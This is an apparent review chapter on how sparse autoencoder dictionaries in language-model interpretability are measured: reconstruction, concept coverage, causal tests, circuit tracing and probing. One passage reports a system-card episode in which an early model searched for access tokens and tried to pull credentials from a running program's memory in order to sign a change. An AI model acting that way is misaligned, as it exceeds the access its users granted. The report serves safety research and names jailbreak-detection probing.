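Explained variance and loss recovered don't depend on whether the latents mean anything. A dictionary with two latents for each dimension of the activations, one for positive values and one for negative, reproduces every activation exactly, so it scores 100% on both measures without separating any concepts. Limiting L0 rules out this dictionary, but Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that sparse dictionaries can also explain most of the variance while recovering few of the true features.

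### What a larger dictionary buys

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4 dictionaries of many sizes and fitted a formula to the share of variation they left unexplained. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the formula is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't contain $n$, so it sets a floor however many latents are added. The table gives the explained variance implied by the formula.

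| Dictionary size | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 58% | 66% |
| About 1 million | 64% | 72% |
| About 16 million | 70% | 77% |
| About 1 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 82% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the largest dictionary the team trained, so they show only where the fitted trend leads. In the middle rows, increasing the dictionary from 1 million to 16 million latents, with 32 active, adds about 6 percentage points of explained variance. Keeping the dictionary at 1 million and allowing 128 active latents adds about 8 points. A team can therefore increase explained variance by raising L0, but this makes the description of every token longer.

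The researchers had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other structure besides sparse features or, in the extreme case, noise, which is much harder to reconstruct.

They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active latents. Finding ten million latents in a small model and ten million in a large one is therefore not equal progress, even if both dictionaries are equally interpretable, because the larger model probably has much more left to explain.

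### The unexplained remainder

If the missing variation consisted entirely of features the dictionary had not yet learned, more latents would eventually capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the errors fit this description. Using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tried to predict each SAE's error vector $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from the original activation $\mathbf{x}$ with a linear map.

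The toy SAE from the first section shows why this might work. Suppose its dictionary had no latent for the end of a proper name. The error on every token that ends a proper name would then include a component along the direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which a linear map could compute from how far the activation extends in that direction. So errors caused by missing features should be largely predictable from the activations.

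In the real models, the linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vectors, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variation in size explained. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The predictable share of the error fell as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed a roughly constant share of the variation in the activations at a given L0. In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, half of it predictable, and a larger one leaves 22%. If the unpredictable part is still 15%, all of the improvement came from the predictable part, which fell from 15% to 7% and now makes up about a third of the error.

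On this reading, some of what remains unexplained may not be undiscovered features, so comparing features found with features remaining, as Amodei does, leaves it out.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of it unexplained, while the one trained on the unpredictable part left 59%. The first SAE's latents were also about 5 points more interpretable. Both differences are small. At other layers, the unpredictable part seemed to shrink somewhat as SAEs got wider, but there were too few published SAEs to be sure.

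The unpredictable part of the error affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. The unpredictable part also doesn't seem to come from a weak encoder. Using a slower search to choose which latents to activate reduced total unexplained variation by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

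The experiment also reveals an easy way to raise explained variance. Anyone could add the fitted linear map to the SAE's output, and the predictable half of the error would disappear. The dictionary would have no new latents and nobody would have learned what the added numbers mean. (A similar remainder limits attribution graphs, which trace how latents affect one another and have a completeness score that the next section covers.)

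### Families of concepts

A more intuitive test is to list things the model knows and count how many have a latent. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count, and "mid-20th-century physicists" would not.

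Claude could list every London borough and name individual streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That frequency is roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

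This is the best evidence in favour of counting. In these families, the number of live latents predicted which concepts a dictionary would include, while the headline figure of 34 million would have been a poor predictor. Dictionaries also included common concepts before rarer ones, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' theory. But the returns diminish steeply, because reaching concepts half as common takes about twice as many live latents. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

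The same dictionaries show both new concepts and splitting. Near the smallest dictionary's latent for San Francisco, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. But the San Francisco latent also split into two latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Borough coverage would rise only if some of the additional latents represented boroughs, so this kind of test is harder to inflate by splitting than a plain count.

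Other changes can still raise the score. SAEs learn what is common in their training text, and the researchers couldn't separate that text's effect from that of Claude's training text because the two were very similar. Training an SAE on many London guidebooks would probably produce more borough latents without any change in Claude. Researchers can also choose more common concepts for the list or accept vaguer labels.

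A low score can be misleading too. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, even if the dictionary has no latent for New York City itself. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested fifteen concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews and found that, in ReLU SAEs, several latents together detected 13 of them better than any single latent did. Across ReLU and TopK designs, however, the best score for 12 of the 15 came from a single TopK latent. A test that looks only for the best single latent would therefore underestimate the ReLU dictionaries more than the TopK ones.

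Gao and colleagues used a broader list of 61 properties, including sentiment and language. For each property, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent and kept the best classifier. In GPT-2 Small, dictionaries with more latents generally did better, and TopK dictionaries did much better than the individual numbers in the residual stream. They acknowledge that such a list rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

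Comparing a dictionary with the raw activations is important because a dictionary can lose coverage as well as add it. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the comparison for AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite data into vectors. It counted how many of 159 categories, taken from existing map products, at least one unit could detect with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

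| Representation | Categories covered |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 153 |
| Raw vectors | 151 |
| SAEs of various designs | 111 to 146 |

Every SAE covered fewer categories than the vectors it was meant to explain. However, the pass mark is lenient, each result comes from one training run, and satellite vectors may behave differently from a language model's activations. Scoring rules can also create an advantage. If each unit counted towards only its best category, the raw vectors could never cover more categories than they have dimensions, and the SAEs would look better simply because they have more units.

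### Games with known answers

Nobody has a full list of what a language model represents. Researchers can get closer to one for models of board games, because they can write down every piece on every square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. The transformers were trained only on lists of moves, but the chess model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes could recover the board position from its activations.

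The researchers listed 768 board properties for chess (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, they found the latent that detected it best and averaged the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

Here $i$ indexes the latents, and a latent counts as on when its activity is above $t$. A second measure, board reconstruction, combines latents. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that indicated a property with at least 95% precision, then used all of those latents to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games. The table gives the best scores.

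| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Splitting would produce a gap like the one between 0.48 and 0.85 in chess. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each fire on a different 25 of them, perhaps because each also requires a certain arrangement of pawns. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so the best F1 score is 0.4. Together the four latents identify all 100 positions, so the dictionary contains the information even though no single latent represents "knight on f3". Counting accurate latents would give four features for this one piece placement.

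The probes still do better on both measures. This isn't surprising, since they learn from labelled positions, but their scores show that the model holds information about the board that the SAEs did not capture.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents. The two sizes did equally well on older, standard measures such as loss recovered, but the larger dictionaries did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

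As with probing scores, some of the gain from a larger dictionary may be due to chance, which is one reason to compare each size with a random model. The researchers wrote the list of properties themselves, so a dictionary gets no credit for representing a strategy they didn't think of. They note that nobody has an equivalent list for natural language.

### Supervised dictionaries

Researchers can build the correct dictionary by hand for a narrow language task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this for a well-studied task in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had suggested that the model uses the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

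The researchers made one vector for each possible value of each fact. The vector for "the other name is Mary", for instance, is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{other name is Mary}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x})$$

This supervised dictionary approximated the relevant activations well with only three active vectors per prompt. Swapping one vector for another, such as Mary's for Anna's, usually changed the model's answer in the same way as replacing the real activations did.

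SAEs trained on prompts from this task gave a poorer but usable approximation, and those trained on general web text did worse still. Changing a name often required altering 32 or more latents in the web-text SAEs. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

At one place in the model where both names affected the answer about equally, SAEs learned latents for many of the non-repeated names but few of the repeated ones. This held across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The vectors for the non-repeated names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. The researchers call this failure to learn the repeated names feature occlusion. Adding more latents didn't fix it, because a shortage of latents wasn't the cause.

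The same SAEs also tended to use many more than two latents for facts with only two possible values, such as which name comes first. A dictionary could therefore have more than enough latents for the task and still leave out much of what the model uses. Comparison with a supervised dictionary can reveal both problems, but only where researchers already know which facts matter. If they chose an incomplete set of facts, an SAE could match the supervised dictionary and miss the same facts.

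### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. Imagine sending the activations to a colleague who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message must say which latent it is and how active it is. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each activity, a token takes at most about

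$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activity, that is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activation values at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and activate only one. Its L0 would be the lowest possible, but identifying the active entry would take a long message. The paper puts the length at 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a mistake, because its formula gives only about 2,006. With the lower figure, the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variation while the other two methods lose nothing.

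Under this measure, doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, because there are twice as many latents to choose from. The total falls only if L0 drops from 65 to 62 or below at the same error. An ordinary comparison of L0 and error would count any fall in L0 as an improvement.

The measure also helps distinguish useful combinations from wasteful ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table uses a more exact description length that gives shorter codes to common latents.

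| | A and B independent | A and B usually together |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with both | 1% | 8% |
| L0 with two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits per token with two latents | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bits per token with three latents | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The third latent lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when A and B usually occur together. This sensibly separates the earlier examples of shapes and colours. "Blue square" doesn't warrant a latent because blue and square are independent, but "stop sign" does because red and octagonal occur together often enough in street scenes.

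Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, very wide ones learned something close to whole digits, and narrow ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that can appear in several digits.

They tested the method only on this simple dataset, so we don't know whether it would pick out equally sensible units in a language model. The formula also penalizes size only lightly. Going from 1 million to 32 million latents adds only five bits per active latent, and the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, on the grounds that they become negligible when spread over enough data. More data doesn't reduce the work for a person who has to read all the labels.

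A shorter description can also come from rounding the activities more coarsely or accepting a larger error. A short description isn't necessarily readable, so the researchers also require that people can understand each latent without reference to the others.

### Counting latents by how much they do

A count gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that fires once in ten million tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead use an entropy-equivalent count, a measure borrowed from ecology. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activity in a sample of text, then

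$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is about 2.6, meaning the activity is as concentrated as it would be among 2.6 equally active latents. Dividing this result by the number of live latents gives the utilization, here about 64%.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. One new design takes the average activation of a passage and predicts the average for a neighbouring passage. Its utilization was 32.5%, more than five times that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the BatchTopK figure was below 6.5%. If the latents the researchers sampled were typical, activity in the BatchTopK dictionary was as concentrated as it would be among fewer than about 4,300 equally active latents. Yet nearly all the latents in every dictionary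 were alive by the usual definition, since fewer than 0.025% had been inactive over the previous ten million tokens.

The adjusted count helps show when a small share of a large dictionary's latents accounts for most of its activity. It is weaker as a measure of coverage, because splitting a very common latent for commas into ten equally active ones raises it, while adding a correct latent for a rare disease barely changes it. Latents that fire at random would reach 100% if they were all equally active.

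## Whether the model uses the latents

The fifth premise of the argument is that the model uses what the latents describe. Researchers test this by changing a latent's activity and seeing what happens to the output.

Without such a test, it is easy to confuse what makes a latent fire, what information it carries, and how it affects the model. A label usually describes the text on which the latent fires. The information is whatever someone could infer from the latent's activity, which the model may never use. The effect is how the model's behaviour changes when that activity changes.

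### Switching latents off and turning them up

In ablation, researchers run the model as far as the dictionary's layer, subtract one latent's contribution from the activation vector, and let the remaining layers finish:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the toy example from the first section, the San Francisco latent contributed (3, 4, 0, 0) to the vector (5.1, 3.9, 0.6, 1.0), so ablating it leaves (2.1, −0.1, 0.6, 1.0). If the model then becomes less likely to mention San Francisco, the latent's contribution mattered for that prediction.

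Researchers can ablate a latent only when it is already active, but they can steer with any latent by adding its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$, giving $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the latent.

A large enough change along almost any direction will disturb a model, so both tests need a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group of latents that share a concept with a random set of the same size, drawn from the same layers but outside all such groups. If both change the output equally, the concept in the label probably doesn't explain the effect.

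### A latent for risky code

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines an episode in which a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change, and the user replied that it had done so before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

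A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout the episode, most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading the memory, so the label was right about when the latent fired. From the label alone, one might guess that the latent drives risky behaviour, so that suppressing it would make the model safer, or that it works as a warning, so that suppressing it would make the model more aggressive.

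In the steering tests, both amplifying and suppressing the latent made the model search for credentials less. When the latent was amplified, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When it was suppressed, the model did not consider inspecting the running program and pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other episodes, moderate amplification of such latents made the bad action more likely, and stronger amplification made the model refuse.

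Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. A small increase may activate the idea of the action, while a large one triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" latent were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the highest similarities were only 0.13, so the explanation is tentative.

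The same investigation found that directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed", which came from stories rather than the SAE, made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A count of labelled latents would not reflect any of this. These experiments used early versions of the model, so the final version may behave differently.

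### Swapping one value between two prompts

A stricter test checks whether a latent plays the specific role its label implies. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy selected values from one run into the other. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition.

Suppose some latents represent whether the last digits of a sum produce a carry, as they do in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. Researchers run the model on both sums, then rerun the first with only those latents set to their values from the second. If the latents represent the carry and the model uses it, the answer should change from 42 to 32. An answer of 42 would mean the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean it had copied the whole second sum. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted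 answer. The editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on their random controls works similarly but uses facts about cities.

The benchmark compares several kinds of unit. A trained procedure selects which SAE latents, principal components or individual dimensions of the activation vector to swap, while a supervised method called distributed alignment search learns new directions for the variable in question. The table gives the average score across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets. "Answer position" is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice science question.

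| Units swapped | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Individual dimensions | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

SAE latents did clearly worse than individual dimensions on answer position and no better on the carry in Gemma. The SAEs had many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, but the extra units did not make these variables easier to isolate. The test does not measure readability, so a latent may still be much easier to label than a dimension. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from methods that use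 nonlinear functions, so the supervised scores in the table are not the best possible.

### Whether a set of latents is enough

Most behaviour depends on many latents at once. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which can consist of latents as well as neurons, and test whether a circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary. For sufficiency, they keep the circuit's activity and replace everything outside it, for example with values from another prompt. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as faithfulness:

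$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, such as how much higher the model scores one answer than another, and "nothing" means the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 for "nothing" and 4.2 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is $(4.2 - 1)/(5 - 1)$, or 80%.

To test necessity, researchers do the reverse and replace only the circuit. If the score falls from 5 to 1.4, the model needs the circuit for nearly all of its performance. If it falls only to 3.8, the rest of the model can achieve most of that performance alone.

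A circuit that contains the whole model always has a faithfulness of 100%, so the score means little unless the circuit is small. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Methods score better this way if they explain the behaviour with fewer parts, whereas a feature count goes up with every part added.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

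Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, responded to earlier work by Marks and colleagues in which an SAE's errors carried a significant part of the causal effect on the output. They changed what the SAE is trained to do. They put its reconstruction back into GPT-2 Small, left the model's own weights unchanged, and trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions:

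$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term measures how much the predictions with the SAE inserted, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, differ from the original ones, $\mathbf{y}$. The second is the usual penalty on activity. A latent that improves the reconstruction without affecting the predictions no longer reduces the loss.

The researchers compared three SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions. Each started with 46,080 latents.

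| What the SAE learned to reproduce | Live latents | L0 | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 26,000 | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 22,000 | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 15,000 | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The third SAE preserved the predictions best, though it had 42% fewer live latents than the first and about half as many active per token. Its latents were at least as interpretable. Ranking the three by feature count would put them in the wrong order, and Braun and colleagues treat fewer live latents as better, all else equal. Enlarging the standard dictionary to 76,800 latents did not noticeably improve its trade-off between L0 and loss.

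The standard SAE's latents were also closer to their nearest neighbours, which suggests more splitting. Some of the gap in the number of live latents could come from training settings, because a higher learning rate also reduces that number with little harm, up to a point. The lower L0 is stronger evidence that the standard SAE used latents for things that matter little to the predictions.

The second SAE's reconstruction led to quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same intermediate steps. The third SAE was meant to achieve both, and its errors in later layers were about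 as small as the standard SAE's. However, end-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long.

### Tracing a prediction through the latents

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow whole computations. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder with 10 million latents, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

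To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding the missing parts back as fixed quantities. They then build an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the output and the corrections, called error nodes. Its links show how much each node directly contributes to another. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder works as the model does.

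Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher who reaches one cannot trace the computation back further. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the latents related to refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. Let $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from node $u$, ignoring whether the contribution is positive or negative. The total influence along paths of every length is then

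$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

For an output $t$, tokens $E$ and error nodes $R$, the scores are

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v \left(1 - \sum_{r \in R} \hat{A}_{v,r}\right)}{\sum_v w_v}$$

where $v$ runs over the nodes with inputs and $w_v$ is the influence of $v$ on the output. Replacement is the share of influence that can be followed all the way from the prompt to the output without meeting an error node. Completeness looks at one step at a time, so it gives partial credit. If a path has four steps and 10% of the input at each comes from an error node, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is only $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

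On one example prompt, the transcoder with 10 million latents had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of ordinary per-layer transcoders, also with 10 million latents in total, scored 0.78 and 0.37, so the same number of latents explained very different shares of the computation. Adding latents helped, with diminishing returns, but changing the type of transcoder helped more.

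Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported newer scores for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They used 100 prompts to compare four cross-layer transcoders, each with about 1.18 million latents (32,768 in each of 36 layers).

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 67.8% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 72.4% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
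| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 71.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 72.9% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU came second on replacement even though it had the worst reconstruction and 41% of its latents were dead. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. The best design fixes the total number of active latents per token but lets the number in each layer vary.

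*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, on the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ, so these figures do not show that its transcoders are better.

Neither score requires anyone to understand the latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph using all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because the graph leaves nothing out. The score is informative only alongside the number of active units and some check of what those units mean.

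A graph with a high score can also leave out the most interesting step. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced the letter B to a latent that fires on text following "(b)", but it did not show why the model chose that option. The choice depended on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and these graphs hold attention fixed. In a companion paper on the same model, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

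Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by ablation. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the model. But when they disturbed both the original model and its transcoder version, the two responses diverged over later layers. Larger dictionaries showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction and clearly worse agreement in size. Their graphs scored better, but they were not more faithful in this respect.

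The transcoders, especially the larger ones, also showed splitting. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none, so researchers have to group several latents by hand to explain this one behaviour.

### What an intervention can miss

Interventions may put a model into a state it never normally reaches. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push a latent to a negative multiple of its original activity before the output changed meaningfully, although these latents are never negative in ordinary use. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym with "DAG". Suppressing a latent for saying words whose second letter is A had little effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. The small effect at −1 doesn't prove that the latent is unimportant, and the larger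 effect at −5 may be partly due to the unnatural activations.

Interchange interventions reduce this problem by using values that the model produces on another prompt, but the combination of values can still be new. For example, the addition test puts "no carry" into a sum whose last digits are 7 and 5, a combination that no ordinary prompt would produce.

The model may also compensate for an ablation. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce an answer. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, so testing them one at a time would count neither as used. Ablating both would show that the model relies on the pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate.

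It recommends testing in both directions. Damaging parts of a working run reveals the parts of an AND gate, because losing either one makes the answer wrong. In an OR gate, either part is enough to produce the right answer, so each can be found by restoring it in a damaged run.

Some latents affect the output by being inactive. In Haiku, latents for known people suppress others that would otherwise produce a reply that the model can't answer. Ablating the active latents one by one would not directly identify the inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

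## Whether the latents help with a task

The sixth and last premise of the argument is that knowing the latents helps someone do something. A latent can have an accurate label and be used by the model without helping anyone. Testing the premise requires a task whose result people can check, and a baseline showing the result they would have got without the latents.

Suppose a latent fires on 95% of requests for help with a crime. That sounds useful, but if a simple classifier trained on the same activations catches 98% with no more false alarms, nobody needs the latent for this job. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, turned this comparison into a general test. Let $B$ be the methods a practitioner already has and $S$ the methods that use SAEs. The benefit of having SAEs is

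$$\Delta = P(\text{best of } B \text{ and } S) - P(\text{best of } B)$$

where $P$ is performance on new examples. The practitioner has to choose the best method on separate validation data, before seeing the new examples. The benefit can therefore be negative, because an extra method sometimes looks best in validation and then does worse in use.

### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues applied the test to probes, which are classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For the SAE probes, they fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, applied to the raw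 activations of Gemma 2 9B.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe performed best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes made average performance slightly worse. The researchers had expected latents to help more when data were poor, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful units is less able to overfit a small sample. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one answer rare, but still found no average benefit. When they flipped some training labels at random or changed the style or language of the test texts, plain logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe.

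The dictionaries in these experiments ranged from about 16,000 latents to about a million, but their size made relatively little difference to how well the probes performed. A laboratory could therefore have reported about 60 times as many latents without getting noticeably better probes. Raising L0 did help, as did giving each probe more latents.

One latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone choosing a latent for a multilingual filter could not have predicted this failure from the label.

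The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. When they switched to the highest activity, on 60 of the datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to read, the SAE probes won on 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from a weak comparison. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that this happened repeatedly, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

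In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on prompts that used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules). According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly and SAEs did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. Less than a year earlier, the same group had released *Gemma Scope*, which has 30 million latents.

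### Steering a model's output

Steering seems a more natural use for a dictionary, since every latent comes with its own direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared it with other ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

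$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This penalizes a common failure of steering, in which the model mentions the bridge in every sentence but never answers the question.

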